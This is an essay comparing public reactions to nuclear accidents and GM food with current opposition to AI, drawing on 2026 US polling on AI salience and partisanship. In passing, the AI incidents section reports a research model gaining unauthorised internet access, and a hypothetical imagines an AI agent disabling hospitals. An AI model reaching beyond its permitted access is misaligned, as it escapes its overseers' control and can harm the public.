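Chernobyl was close to a natural experiment because fallout from a single accident reached most of Europe. *Shifting Public Perceptions of Nuclear Risk* (Hohenemser and Renn, 1988) compares polls from just before and just after the accident. Opposition to nuclear power rose by about 30 percentage points in Finland, Greece and Yugoslavia, 12 in France and 6 in the United States. A year later it had fallen somewhat, but it had not returned to its earlier level in any country. In Yugoslavia it was still 24 points higher than before the accident. The increase was more lasting than the one after Three Mile Island, as we would expect from a far worse accident.

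Protest varied even more than opinion. Koopmans and Duyvendak counted protests in one national newspaper in each of four countries. The table shows their results alongside Hohenemser and Renn's figures for each country's average radiation dose over 50 years.

| Country | Average dose (millisieverts) | State of the movement before Chernobyl | Protest afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| West Germany | 0.95 | In the middle of a large campaign | Surged |
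| Switzerland | 0.72 | Facing the start of work on a disputed reactor | A few mass demonstrations |
| Netherlands | 0.23 | Mostly inactive since a defeat in 1981 | No change |
| France | 0.22 | Marginal since 1981 | Slightly more protests, hardly more protesters |

Koopmans and Duyvendak conclude that whether the Chernobyl accident led to mass protest depended on existing campaigns and political openings. West Germans were already fighting a planned nuclear fuel reprocessing plant at Wackersdorf in Bavaria, where a demonstration had drawn 80,000 people less than a month before the accident. In France, the Socialists had dropped their opposition to nuclear power after winning office in 1981, and the anti-nuclear movement had collapsed.

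The doses in the table match the protests almost as closely as the campaigns do, so four national totals can't show which of the two explains the protests. Hohenemser and Renn found that opinion did shift more where people received more radiation. Local protests are better evidence for Koopmans and Duyvendak's view. Germans held mass demonstrations at Brokdorf, in the north, where there was little fallout. Germans in Saarbrücken also demonstrated against a French plant across the border at Cattenom, while the French did not protest against it.

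Dutch opinion is also hard to explain by fallout alone. *Beliefs, Attitudes, and Intentions toward Nuclear Energy before and after Chernobyl* (1989) surveyed the same people repeatedly and found that they thought a catastrophic accident increasingly likely until the end of 1987. Yet the few Dutch rallies after Chernobyl drew only a few dozen people. The government, facing an election, had quickly postponed its decision on two new reactors, which left protesters with nothing to stop. The Swiss government postponed its disputed reactor that October, with much the same result.

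Governments also affected what people thought had happened. Some German states and towns closed playgrounds and banned the sale of fresh vegetables while the federal government in Bonn said there was no acute danger. French officials declared the food safe, and no other authority contradicted them. Lettuces went uneaten in the fields at Kehl, in Germany, while people across the Rhine in Strasbourg could eat very similar ones.

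### Similar complaints, different states

Kitschelt (1986), in *Political Opportunity Structures and Political Protest*, had already asked why similar opposition to nuclear power took such different forms in four democracies. According to Meyer's summary, he attributed the differences to two features of the state: whether outsiders can get a hearing from policymakers, and whether the government can carry out a policy once it has decided on one.

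| Country | Open to outsiders? | Able to carry out its policy? | Expected style of protest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | Yes | Yes | Work through parties and elections |
| United States | Yes | No | Work through hearings, lawsuits and legislatures |
| West Germany | No | No | Confront the government, with a fair chance of delaying it |
| France | No | Yes | Confront the government, with little chance of changing its plans |

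The reaction to Three Mile Island fits reasonably well. Sweden's parties put nuclear power to a national referendum, in which the option of building six more reactors narrowly won with about 39 percent of the vote. In West Germany, more than 50,000 people protested against a nuclear waste site at Gorleben, and the state's prime minister said he could not proceed against such opposition. The French government continued its nuclear program. Nelkin reports that over 75 percent of French people thought a similar accident could happen in France and that nobody would tell them the truth about it, yet support for the program rose slightly.

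Kitschelt's scheme has only one country in each box, so something else about France could explain the French result. Seabrook also fits poorly, since thousands of Americans chose confrontation in a country where the theory predicts lawsuits. *Campaigns, skirmishes and battles* (1990), a later study of the same dispute in the United States, France and West Germany, calls the approach too simplistic to explain such variety.

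In *Explaining the Political Outcomes of Social Movements*, Kolb widened the comparison to 18 countries. He found that outcomes depended on the structure of the state, but also on public opinion, conflict within the elite and the movement's demands. He expected movements to do better where they only had to keep nuclear power out, because a government that has already built reactors has more to lose. AI companies have already spent heavily on data centers and models, so by the same reasoning a demand to shut down existing systems would be much harder to win than a condition on new ones.

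Partial success may also keep a movement going. By 1988 France had exceeded its 1974 target for nuclear power's share of electricity, while the Netherlands had reached only 11 percent of its target. Both had fewer protesters for their size than West Germany and Switzerland, which reached 72 and 84 percent of their targets. Koopmans and Duyvendak infer that partial success attracts the most people because it shows that protest works and leaves something to fight. Public opinion seems to have followed the movements' success as well. The French grew slightly friendlier to nuclear power between 1978 and 1987, while Danes and Italians turned strongly against it. However, the 1987 poll came after Chernobyl, so the accident may account for some of the change.

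### Have AI incidents worked in the same way?

AI has already had several incidents that could trigger a mass movement. Families have blamed chatbots for serious harm to teenagers, and some have sued. AI agents have been involved in major hacking incidents. In September 2026 OpenAI paused training of its most capable models for less than two weeks after a research model gained limited access to the internet.

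None of these produced an obvious jump like the one Harris recorded in 1979. Negative views of AI have risen over several years, but that trend also reflects layoffs, electricity bills and other complaints about AI. Hardly any voters named AI as a reason for their choice in November 2026, a few weeks after OpenAI's pause. An incident could still have moved opinion briefly or changed the minds of parents in particular, but we could tell only if a pollster had asked the same question just before and just after it.

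Membership of campaign groups would be a better test than opinion, but it requires counts from before and after each incident. Looking only at incidents that a growing group mentions in its recruiting would also be a mistake. Koopmans and Duyvendak criticize research on nuclear accidents on these grounds, because researchers tended to study the accidents that led to protest and overlook the rest. In the meantime, the size of existing groups is informative. PauseAI's largest protest drew 300 people, whereas 18,000 came to Seabrook the year before Three Mile Island.

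The incidents also lacked several things that Three Mile Island had.

| Incident | Victims the public can identify | A clear culprit | Groups ready to use it | A decision to block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm to young chatbot users | Yes | Usually one company, which may dispute the cause | Parents and child safety groups | Court cases and bills about minors |
| Major hacking incidents | Mostly companies and their customers | Blame divides among attacker, developer and victim | Few | None obvious |
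| OpenAI's training pause | None known | OpenAI | Small AI safety groups | None, since OpenAI stopped and restarted by itself |

Harm to children comes closest. It has identifiable victims, parents who can speak for them, and a company to blame. But the natural remedy is a rule about how AI is used, such as an age limit. The pause had more to do with safety regulation but much less to do with people's lives. It may even have calmed people, as the Dutch and Swiss postponements did in 1986, because it is hard to protest against a company that has already stopped.

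An AI accident could have a much larger effect without killing anyone. Three Mile Island's victims were mainly people who had to leave home, and they all knew which company ran the reactor. If an AI agent disabled a region's hospitals for three days and the developer at first denied that its model was responsible, patients and nurses would know they had been affected, and the false denial would make the developer an easy target. Nurses' unions and patient groups already exist, so they could recruit in the first week, before interest faded.

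The accident would still need to coincide with something that opponents could stop. Germans had Gorleben in 1979 and Wackersdorf in 1986, and people near Three Mile Island had the plant's restart. After an AI accident in the United States, the closest equivalent might be a data center awaiting a permit. Local groups already know how to fight one, so much of the anger could go there, even if the hospitals had failed because nobody had tested the model properly. A testing bill close to a vote would give people something else to campaign for, but somebody would have to introduce it before the accident and tell the nurses about it.

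## Why Europe rejected genetically modified food and the United States did not

The movement against genetically modified (GM) food won in Europe without a food-safety accident. GM crops are plants whose genes scientists have altered in the laboratory, for example to help soybeans survive a weedkiller. Americans and Europeans began eating the same GM soybeans at about the same time, and no one is confirmed to have fallen ill from them. Yet by the summer of 1999, GM ingredients were disappearing from British shops and the European Union had stopped approving new GM crops, while American farmers had planted millions of acres of GM crops.

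### Europe from 1996 to 1999

In March 1996 the British government admitted that mad cow disease (BSE) had probably spread to people, after years of assuring them that beef was safe. That autumn the first American shipments of Roundup Ready soybeans arrived. Monsanto, an American company, had designed them to survive its weedkiller Roundup. Traders had mixed them with ordinary beans, and soy goes into many processed foods, so shoppers could not tell which products contained them. According to The Nation's *The Politics of Food*, Monsanto's British spokeswoman told campaigners that "people will have Roundup Ready soya, whether they like it or not".

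Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell, became news in February 1997. Dolly had no connection to GM crops, but within three days press coverage moved from animal cloning to eugenics and designer babies (Gaskell 2000, *Agricultural Biotechnology and Public Attitudes in the European Union*). In August 1998 the biochemist Arpad Pusztai said on British television that GM potatoes had harmed rats. The potatoes contained a snowdrop protein that protects plants against insects. The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, reviewed the work in May 1999 and judged the experiments flawed (edie, *Royal Society criticises Lancet publication of GM research*), but most of the big supermarkets had already acted by then.

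Iceland, a small British supermarket chain whose chief executive belonged to Greenpeace, announced in early 1998 that its own-brand products would contain no GM ingredients. Larger chains followed over the next year. In April 1999 Tesco, the largest of them, said it would remove GM ingredients from its own-brand products where it could, and the British branches of the food manufacturers Unilever and Nestlé made similar announcements.

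In June 1999 ministers from Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would block new GM approvals until the European Union had stricter rules on labeling and tracing. An approval needed 62 of the 87 votes in the council of ministers, and these five countries held 30. The European Commission, the union's executive, could legally approve a crop when the ministers deadlocked, but it stopped doing so. The five countries' opposition therefore led to a moratorium on new approvals, although no law established one.

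### The same years in the United States

GM food arrived in the United States earlier than in Europe and with less secrecy. In May 1994 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared the Flavr Savr, a GM tomato that stayed firm for longer. It went on sale three days later with a label and a cheerful brochure, according to Invention & Technology's *The Growth Of Genetically Modified Foods*. Farmers began planting GM soybeans and corn widely in 1996. Within about five years, GM seed made up more than half of American soybeans, a quarter of the corn and over 70 percent of the cotton, as Issues in Science and Technology's *More than a Food Fight* reports.

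American opponents also had frightening stories. In 1999 scientists reported in *Nature* that pollen from a GM corn could harm monarch butterfly larvae. But Raeburn (2000), in *Genetically Modified Foods*, points out that farmers had already planted such corn across the grain belt. In September 2000 campaigners found StarLink, a GM corn that regulators had approved only for animal feed, in taco shells. The manufacturer recalled the shells and StarLink left the market, but the other GM crops stayed.

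Campaigners also had few official decisions to fight. The FDA announced in 1992 that most GM foods needed neither special approval nor a label, so companies mostly consulted it voluntarily. Opponents sued over this policy in 1998 and lost in 2000. Without labels, it was hard for worried shoppers to avoid GM food. *How French culture influences the framing of genetic modifications on the internet* lists the lack of mandatory labeling as an important reason Americans accept GM food more than Europeans do.

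Americans also had more to gain. The seed companies were largely American, and farmers who bought the seeds got easier weed control. Europeans mostly saw an imported ingredient from a foreign company, which British campaigners portrayed as an American bully.

The best-known comparison of European and American opinion appeared in *Science* in 1999. Gaskell and his colleagues used surveys of about 1,000 people in each of 17 European countries in 1996 and an American survey from 1997. The Irish Times' *Americans are 'more positive' about GM foods than Europeans* reports that Europeans were more anxious and trusted regulators less. Americans were much more supportive of GM food, even though they knew less of the textbook science, but they were less supportive than Europeans of genetic testing and animal-to-human transplants.

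It is unclear how much those American answers meant. The Cultural Cognition Project, which studies how people judge risks, argues that ordinary Americans have no opinion about GM food and simply eat it. In *U.S. public opinion divided over biotechnology?*, Priest (2000) thought the picture of untroubled Americans was both accurate and misleading. Either way, few Americans cared enough to give campaigners much help.

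### How a few supermarkets changed an industry

Europe's consistent opponents were also a minority. In 1996 and 1999, pollsters asked Europeans whether GM food was useful, risky, morally acceptable and worth encouraging. Gaskell sorted the answers into three common patterns and set aside everyone who didn't fit one. The table gives his percentages, first of the people who fit a pattern and then of everyone surveyed.

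| View of GM food | 1996, people with a clear view | 1999, people with a clear view | 1996, everyone | 1999, everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support it and see no risk | 31 | 22 | 16 | 10 |
| Support it despite some risk | 30 | 25 | 16 | 11 |
| Oppose it | 39 | 53 | 20 | 24 |

Among people with a clear view of GM food, opponents became a majority mainly because supporters stopped having a clear view. Consistent opposition rose by only four points among everyone surveyed, but a quarter of the public was consistently opposed, which was more than enough to worry supermarkets. Many more people were uneasy. *Public perception of plant gene technologies worldwide* cites surveys in which 86 percent of Europeans were reluctant about GM food in 1999.

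Suppose a chain makes a yearly profit of $m$ on each customer, and replacing GM ingredients costs it $c$ per customer. If a share $s$ of its customers would otherwise shop elsewhere, replacing the ingredients pays when

$$s \times m > c.$$

With invented figures of £500 for $m$ and £5 for $c$, the chain should give in once more than 1 percent of customers would leave. The other 99 percent matter only if some of them would miss the product. GM soy gave shoppers no benefit they could notice, so hardly anyone would have changed supermarkets to get it.

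Each withdrawal also made the next one more likely. A chain that advertised itself as free of GM ingredients gave worried shoppers an alternative, which raised $s$ for its rivals. Suppliers who had found non-GM soy for one chain could sell it to others, which lowered $c$. Gaskell writes that the chains followed Iceland more to protect their competitive position than because they thought the food unsafe. But people in his focus groups said the withdrawals confirmed their suspicion that "We've been eating these unsafe things for years and nobody told us."

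*Targeting capital*, by Schurman and Munro, uses the structure of the food industry to explain why the British movement effectively closed the British market to genetically modified food while a similar American movement had a negligible effect. In Britain a handful of supermarkets sold most of the groceries, much of it under their own names, so a scare about soy threatened the reputation they competed on. Activists needed to frighten only a few executives, rather than persuade every shopper or farmer, because the supermarkets' orders then changed what manufacturers and grain traders supplied. American grocery sales were spread over more companies, and shoppers were more likely to blame a manufacturer's brand than the shop. *Fighting "frankenfoods"*, Schurman's article on Western Europe, calls industry structure a primary reason for the movement's success there.

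Two American cases support this account, because opponents won there when a few buyers mattered. Monsanto withdrew its insect-resistant potato after McDonald's and other large buyers turned it down around 2000, which left farmers little reason to grow it. Monsanto also gave up its GM spring wheat in May 2004. RAND's *Perceptions of Food That Are an Ocean Apart* (2004) explains that many American and Canadian farmers feared Europe and Japan would refuse to buy it. Americans trusted the FDA no less on potatoes or wheat than on soy, so trust can't account for the difference.

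American activists kept trying to recreate this kind of pressure. *Biotechnology activism is dead; long live biotechnology activism!* (Pechlaner, 2023) describes a movement that reinvented itself after every setback, using methods including corporate campaigns, independent testing and local bans.

### Did mad cow disease, the press, trade or values cause it?

The countries that suffered most from BSE were not the most opposed to GM food, though many people blame the disease for Europe's opposition and Gaskell thought it had made Europeans more alert to the dangers of industrial farming. Among people with a clear view in 1999, opponents made up 81 percent in Greece, 70 percent in Austria and 59 percent in Sweden, and none of these countries had yet found BSE in its own herds. In Britain, which had recorded well over 150,000 cases, opponents made up 53 percent, the same as the European average.

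News of BSE crossed borders, and the 1996 survey came after the British admission, so the survey can't show what Europeans thought beforehand. BSE did not create the activist movement, which *Ideas, thinkers, and social networks* (Schurman and Munro, 2006) traces to the United States about thirty years earlier. BSE probably mattered most because it made supermarkets nervous, as they had just seen their customers stop buying beef.

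Hostile press coverage is a weaker explanation, at least for the period before the supermarkets acted. Gaskell's team found that between 1984 and 1996 European papers carried more stories about food biotechnology than the Washington Post did, and that their coverage was generally more positive. The team suspected that the number of headlines itself made readers suspicious. That is plausible, but one newspaper is a small sample of the American press, and the data end before the news about Dolly the cloned sheep and Pusztai's research on GM potatoes.

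Some Americans suspected that Europe wanted to protect its farmers. The Wilson Quarterly's *Regulating 'Frankenfoods'* warned that the European rules could become a protectionist tool, and Stephan's *Revisiting the Transatlantic Divergence over GMOs* notes that a World Trade Organization panel ruled against the Europeans in 2006. But breaking trade rules does not prove a protectionist motive. Europe grew very little soy, so it had few soy farmers to protect, and it could buy non-GM beans from Brazil. European biotechnology companies also lost sales. Protectionism may have made the moratorium easier for some governments to accept, but it doesn't explain why Tesco changed its recipes.

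Stephan thinks scholars have neglected deeper cultural differences. Europeans tend to see farmland as part of the natural environment, a view Gaskell's team thought was less common among Americans. Yet half of the Europeans who supported GM food and saw no risk in it still agreed that it threatened the natural order. Dread distinguished opponents from these supporters better than that belief did, since 84 percent of opponents dreaded the idea of GM food, compared with 31 percent of the supporters.

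Values are an especially poor explanation for Britain's rejection of GM food. British supermarkets were the first to drop it, but British shoppers do not seem to have been unusually hostile to it. From February 1996, two British supermarket chains stocked a clearly labelled, cheaper purée made from GM tomatoes, which sold well until the scare. In a 2016 survey, *Japanese Consumer Perceptions of Genetically Modified Food* found that people in France and Japan resisted several kinds of GM crop more strongly than people in Britain and the United States did.

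Another explanation, given in *The Regulation of GMOs in Europe and the United States*, is that European politics had recently changed how it dealt with risk. This explains the June 1999 block better than it explains the actions of the supermarkets, which hadn't waited for a rule. Distrust gave Europeans a reason to listen to campaigners, and the campaigners could influence decisions by both the supermarkets and the council of ministers. With only Europe and the United States to compare, nobody can say how much each factor contributed.

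### What the most determined opponents knew

Scientists often hoped that opposition would fade once people understood genetics. Fernbach, Light, Scott and colleagues (2019) give a reason to doubt this in *Extreme opponents of genetically modified foods know the least*. They asked 501 Americans how strongly they opposed GM food and how well they understood it, each on a scale from 1 to 7. The participants then answered 15 true-or-false science questions, such as whether all plants and animals have DNA. For each extra point of opposition, participants on average scored 1.35 points lower on the test and rated their own understanding of GM food 0.26 points higher. Surveys in Germany and France found a similar gap between what people knew and what they thought they knew.

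The finding is narrower than the title suggests. On a science test scored from −45 to 45, the most extreme opponents scored only about eight points below people with no opposition. Most of the questions covered general science, which someone can fail while knowing a good deal about seed patents or food labels. The data also can't show whether ignorance causes opposition. When Fernbach and colleagues asked another group about climate change, they found no significant pattern. Robinson (2019), in *Are GM food opponents stupid?*, a reply on a site that campaigns against GM crops, disputes whether the evidence is sound.

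Knowledge also can't explain why Europe and the United States differed, since Americans knew less but were more accepting of genetically modified food. The lesson for AI companies is that their fiercest critics may not feel they need an explanation.

### Who can refuse AI?

A small movement against AI could succeed in the same way where buyers, insurers, school systems or employers can easily do without the product. School districts are the clearest examples so far.

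New York City's schools proposed rules in March 2026 that left most decisions about student use of AI to individual teachers. Parents protested, and in June, 29 of the 51 city council members asked for a pause, according to GovTech's *New York City Council Asks Schools to Pause AI Adoption* (2026). On September 2 the city barred students through eighth grade from using generative AI. The ban is a one-year pause that affects about 600,000 children, according to *NYC public schools to ban AI for teaching students below 9th grade* (Gould, 2026). *NYC's DOE AI Ban?* (Hidalgo, 2026) credits organized parents with forcing the decision. A coalition of parents, students and teachers, including members of a rank-and-file caucus of the teachers' union, had campaigned for a moratorium.

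Los Angeles announced a one-year moratorium later the same day, covering about 378,000 students on district devices. The connection to campaigners is less direct there, because *LAUSD students barred from AI use* (Dale, 2026) reports that the decision surprised even the school board. Parents who had come to demand a ban had to change their speeches to thanks. The district had also had a bad experience with AI. *LAUSD Adopts Moratorium on Student AI Use* (Blume, 2026) reports that a custom AI platform it launched in 2024 later failed.

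New York's exceptions suggest that the city, like the supermarkets, considered how hard refusal would be, and refused AI mostly where it thought it could manage without it. Gould reports that students with disabilities and those learning English may keep their assistive technology. Taitt notes in *No AI until high school* that teachers can still use approved AI tools to plan lessons and translate materials.

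Refusal was harder to sustain for a software contract in the same school system, because it risked more disruption. The city's school board failed to approve a $1.65 million deal with Oracle in August 2026, but passed it in the fall after officials warned of disruption, according to *Oracle deal wins NYC school board approval* (Zimmerman, 2026). Some members still disliked the company but evidently considered disruption worse.

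School bans put much less pressure on AI developers than the supermarkets put on Monsanto. Ross (2026) points out in *What Do the NYC and LAUSD AI Moratoriums Mean* that students can still use ChatGPT and similar tools at home. Vendors can also switch off a feature for one district and leave it on everywhere else. Grain traders had to keep GM and ordinary soybeans apart from the farm to the factory, so a supermarket's order changed what happened at every step between them. New York officials said they were disabling AI features in 38 programs, according to Chalkbeat's *NYC's new school AI ban explained* (2026). Some vendors still objected when Chalkbeat published the list in October.

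Other districts may not follow either, and most have so far avoided bans of their own. After New York and Los Angeles blocked ChatGPT in the winter of 2022–23, Seattle, Baltimore and Oakland did the same, but within months the first two were moving toward more permissive policies. Mills Rodrigo (2026), in *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums*, expects organized opposition if New York and Los Angeles try to relax their rules again. Such opposition would be a change from 2023 and would make these bans more durable.

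Employers face nearly the opposite incentive from supermarkets. If AI cuts a firm's costs, refusing it helps rivals, unless customers can see the difference and care about it. A publisher whose readers dislike AI illustrations might gain from advertising human artists, much as the supermarket Iceland gained attention by being first to reject GM ingredients, but a bank probably wouldn't gain from processing loans by hand. Unions can make it worthwhile for employers to refuse AI by making it more expensive to use, as Hollywood's screenwriters did in 2023 through a strike that cost them months of wages.

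Fear of claims they can't estimate is enough to make insurers limit their cover for AI, even without public pressure. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability cover. An exclusion stops a company from using AI only if its customers or lenders insist that this use be insured, so the exclusions could restrict AI use considerably or have little effect.

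The most useful refusals for safety regulation would concern something a developer can't change for just one customer, such as how it trained and tested a model. If several hospital chains and state governments bought only from developers that let outsiders test their models before release, the tests would protect other customers too, much as a few supermarkets changed the soy supply for everyone. The New York coalition has taken a small step in that direction by complaining that the city has no metrics for evaluating classroom tools. But parents would want those metrics to cover learning and mental health, and a model could do well on both and still help someone attack a power grid.

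## Is dislike of AI strong enough to decide votes?

British supermarkets dropped genetically modified ingredients to keep a small share of their customers. Politicians have less reason to act on worries about AI, because each voter has one vote to cover many concerns, and AI may be far down the list. Most polls measure only how many people dislike AI. To judge whether that dislike could swing an election, we also need to know how much it matters to people compared with prices, health care and war.

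### Which opinions have changed

Pollsters word their questions about AI so differently that a trend means little unless the same pollster repeats the same question. Four American series come close to this standard:

- Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) gives yearly answers on whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited.
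- Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), which reports surveys with Bentley University, tracks whether people think AI does more harm than good.
- Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) repeats a 2025 question about harm and good in people's own daily lives.
- Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers two rounds of interviews, mostly with the same people, about AI's effect on the country over the next ten years.

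| Percent who | First reading | Later readings | Latest reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are more concerned than excited (Pew) | 37 in November 2021 | 38 in 2022, 52 in 2023, 51 in 2024, 50 in 2025 | 52 in June 2026 |
| Same question, adults under 30 | 31 in November 2021 | 29 in 2022, 42 in 2023, 39 in 2024, 47 in 2025 | 55 in June 2026 |
| Say AI does more harm than good (Gallup and Bentley) | 40 in 2023 | 31 in 2025 | 39 in May 2026 |
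| Same question, adults under 30 | 30 in 2023 | 27 in 2024, 36 in 2025 | 47 in May 2026 |
| Expect more harm than good in their daily lives (Quinnipiac) | 44 in April 2025 | | 55 in March 2026 |
| Expect a negative effect on the country (Annenberg) | 42 in February and March 2026 | | 39 in June and July 2026 |

Concern among all adults has not risen steadily. In Pew's polls, nearly all of the increase came between 2022 and 2023, when ChatGPT was new, and concern has hardly changed since. In Gallup's polls, opinion of AI improved until 2025 and then returned almost exactly to where it had started. The small decline Annenberg found is within the margin of error.

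The largest recent change is Quinnipiac's 11-point rise in the share of people expecting AI to do more harm than good. The share expecting more good than harm fell by only four points, while the share with no opinion fell by seven, from 18 to 11 percent. Many people seem to have formed an opinion of AI for the first time, mostly a negative one, rather than changed an existing opinion.

The clearest trend is among adults under 30, who used to be less negative about AI than the average adult in both the Pew and Gallup polls and are now more negative. In Pew's polls, the share of Americans aged 50 to 64 who are mainly concerned fell from 59 percent in 2023 to 47 percent in 2026, which helps explain why the overall figure has stayed flat. These shifts matter for elections because young adults vote less than older people do.

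Roser (2026), *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys that recruited respondents at random. All five found more negative than positive views of AI, but the size of the gap depends a good deal on wording. Pew offers a middle answer, which 37 percent chose, and only 9 percent were more excited than concerned, so negative views outnumber positive ones by more than five to one. Quinnipiac offers no middle answer, and 34 percent expected more good than harm, which puts the ratio below two to one. Many people in Pew's middle group would probably give a favorable answer if pressed. Roser also notes that Pew worded its question slightly differently in 2021, which makes that year a less certain baseline.

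Different pollsters get similar results when they ask about the speed of AI. In February 2026, 63 percent said AI was advancing too quickly in Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), and 64 percent said it was developing too fast in AP's *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026), published in October. The agreement is reassuring, but the questions were worded differently, so the two results can't show a trend. The share was higher when voters had to choose between two options. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports that eight in ten preferred careful development to rapid advances that would keep the country ahead of rivals like China.

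The most dramatic figure comes from a September 2026 Quinnipiac poll, which asked how concerned people were that future AI "could potentially threaten human survival". Thirty-eight percent were very concerned and another 35 percent somewhat concerned. Roser concludes that most Americans believe the risk exists. That reads a lot into the answers, because the pollsters raised the danger themselves and asked only about whether it could "potentially" happen. In March, 38 percent also said they were very concerned about AI in general, so the answers about survival may reflect much of the same general worry.

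### Why most people object and few vote on it

Pollsters can measure an issue's importance either by having people rate each issue separately, which lets them call everything important, or by making them choose. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) gives October ratings from AP-NORC and Gallup. In Echelon Insights' *June 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026), voters had to pick the country's biggest issue from a list of 16. The leading Gallup figure below comes from Khatib's *Key Issues Shaping American Voters’ Choices* (2026).

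| Poll | What people did | AI or data centers | Leading issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC, October | Named issues among the most important to their vote | AI, 35 percent | Economy, 85 percent |
| Gallup, October | Rated issues "extremely important" to their vote | Building data centers, 30 percent | Economy and health care, 50 percent each |
| Echelon Insights, June | Picked the single biggest issue | AI, 1 percent | Cost of living, 29 percent |

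AI's score falls from 35 percent to 1 percent once people have to choose among issues. Another 3 percent of Echelon's voters put AI second, which brought it level with taxes and drug abuse. Even though Echelon's list reminded people that AI was an option, AI fell well short of the 5 percent that would count as salience in answers to an open question. Similarly, AI was absent from Gallup's list of top issues when McGuire wrote, and Buchanan found 1 percent in November.

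In a Reuters/Ipsos poll taken just before the election, 42 percent of registered voters said limiting data centers was very important or the most important issue (Lange, 2026, *Factbox-Nine things on US voters' minds ahead of midterm elections*). Slightly fewer, 38 percent, said the same about keeping transgender girls and women out of women's sports, an issue both parties have fought hard over. However, 48 percent named the cost of living as the top issue deciding their vote.

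Congressional staff evidently recognized that voters can dislike AI without basing their votes on it. In April, only 6 percent of the senior staff surveyed for Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) expected AI or data centers to be among voters' three most important issues, while 93 percent expected inflation to be among them.

Even 1 percent could matter in a close race. Suppose 1,000 people vote. About 640 think AI is developing too fast, as in AP-NORC's poll, but only 10 consider it the country's biggest issue, as in Echelon's. If those 10 would otherwise split evenly between two candidates, and one candidate wins them all by promising to regulate AI, five votes change sides and the margin changes by 10 votes, or one percentage point. If the 40 people who put AI first or second all voted on it, the margin would change by four points. That is close to the maximum, because most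 of those 40 care more about another issue, which may pull them toward the other candidate.

The calculation also only works if voters can tell the candidates apart on AI, and many can't. In *Poll*, Allan Smith (2026) reports an NBC News survey from March in which 57 percent of registered voters said AI's risks outweighed its benefits. Of the topics the survey covered, only Iran and the Democratic Party were less popular than AI. Yet a plurality of voters didn't think either party was handling AI well. Someone who wants stricter rules but sees no difference between the parties has no reason to base their vote on AI.

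Many people also expect AI to take other people's jobs rather than their own, and other news competes for their attention. Alec Tyson, who leads polling at Ipsos Public Affairs, said in a piece carried by TechYes (2026) that there is "a certain amount of oxygen for the top issues". More than 60 percent of Republicans and of Democrats had told Ipsos that AI should slow down, but few brought up AI when asked what was on their minds.

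Support for safety regulation is broader still and probably just as weak. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86 percent backed independent safety standards even if they slowed development. Legislators can be confident that such a law would offend few voters, and they can cite the figure when the industry claims that the public wants no delay. But the figure puts much less pressure on legislators to support the law, because it doesn't measure how many voters would punish a vote against it.

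### How quickly an issue can rise

AI could matter more to voters in 2028 even if its salience is low in November 2026, because events can quickly make an issue important. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran in February 2026. By April, 14 percent of voters in a Napolitan News Service poll reported by The Daily Signal called Iran the most important political issue, and another 15 percent said foreign policy. By October, 64 percent of adults in AP-NORC's poll counted the war among the most important issues for their vote, nearly twice as many as chose AI.

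A war is an extreme comparison, since it dominates the news and a government can start one overnight. But this one also raised fuel prices, which affected people who weren't following the fighting. Khatib reports that energy prices in September were 20.4 percent higher than a year earlier. AI would probably become important to voters fastest if it affected many households in the same month, as fuel prices did. A slow decline in hiring would be much less likely to have that effect.

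AI could also rise in polls that ask people to name the biggest problem because other issues fall. If the war ended and prices settled, some of the people who now mention them would name something else. But this question may miss part of a backlash. A programmer who blames AI for a layoff may well answer "jobs", and a family angry about a data center may answer "the cost of living". A follow-up question about what people blame for the problem would help.

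### The parties have changed places

In Pew's 2021 and 2023 surveys, Republicans were about 15 points more likely than Democrats to be mainly concerned about AI, according to Tech Brew's *Republicans and Democrats agree on one thing* (2025). The parties were level by 2025. By June 2026 Democrats were more worried, with 56 percent mainly concerned compared with 49 percent of Republicans, a swing of about 22 points in three years.

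The division is much sharper on some questions than others:

| Answer | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| AI's risks are very serious (YouGov, September 2026) | 53 percent | 29 percent |
| Very concerned about AI (Quinnipiac, March 2026) | 49 percent | 28 percent |
| Very or somewhat concerned about AI (Quinnipiac, March 2026) | 89 percent | 78 percent |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI (Annenberg, June and July 2026) | 80 percent | 58 percent |
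| AI is advancing too quickly (YouGov, May and June 2026) | 71 percent | 66 percent |

The September figures come from YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), which put independents between the two parties at 45 percent. The question on speed comes from an earlier YouGov (2026) poll. YouGov's respondents sign up for its panel, and Roser excluded all polls of that type as less reliable. But Quinnipiac, which calls random telephone numbers, found a gap of nearly the same size. The parties disagree mainly about how serious the problem is. Most Republicans are worried too, and majorities of both parties want AI to slow down and the government to do more.

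Part of the change probably reflects who is president. The Trump administration has promoted AI, and Democrats are now more likely than Republicans to doubt that the government can regulate it effectively (Pew Research Center, *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP*, 2026). The Washington Times (2026) reports a similar split over AI companies, which the two parties viewed similarly in 2024. Voters whose party is out of power may also be gloomier in general. Saad (2026), in *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*, found that Democrats attached more importance than Republicans to most issues. If being out of power explains most of the gap between the parties, the gap would shrink or reverse under a Democratic president.

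Climate change shows how such a gap can become permanent. In 1988 George H. W. Bush, a Republican, promised in his campaign to counter the greenhouse effect, and as late as 2008 both presidential nominees supported capping carbon emissions and letting companies trade permits. But Republican and Democratic voters had been drifting apart on the issue since the late 1990s. When the House of Representatives passed such a cap in 2009, only eight Republicans voted for it, and the Senate never passed the bill. When Congress passed a large climate law in 2022, no Republicans voted for it. Both parties could easily share a general concern about the climate, but that became much harder once a bill threatened particular industries with allies in one party.

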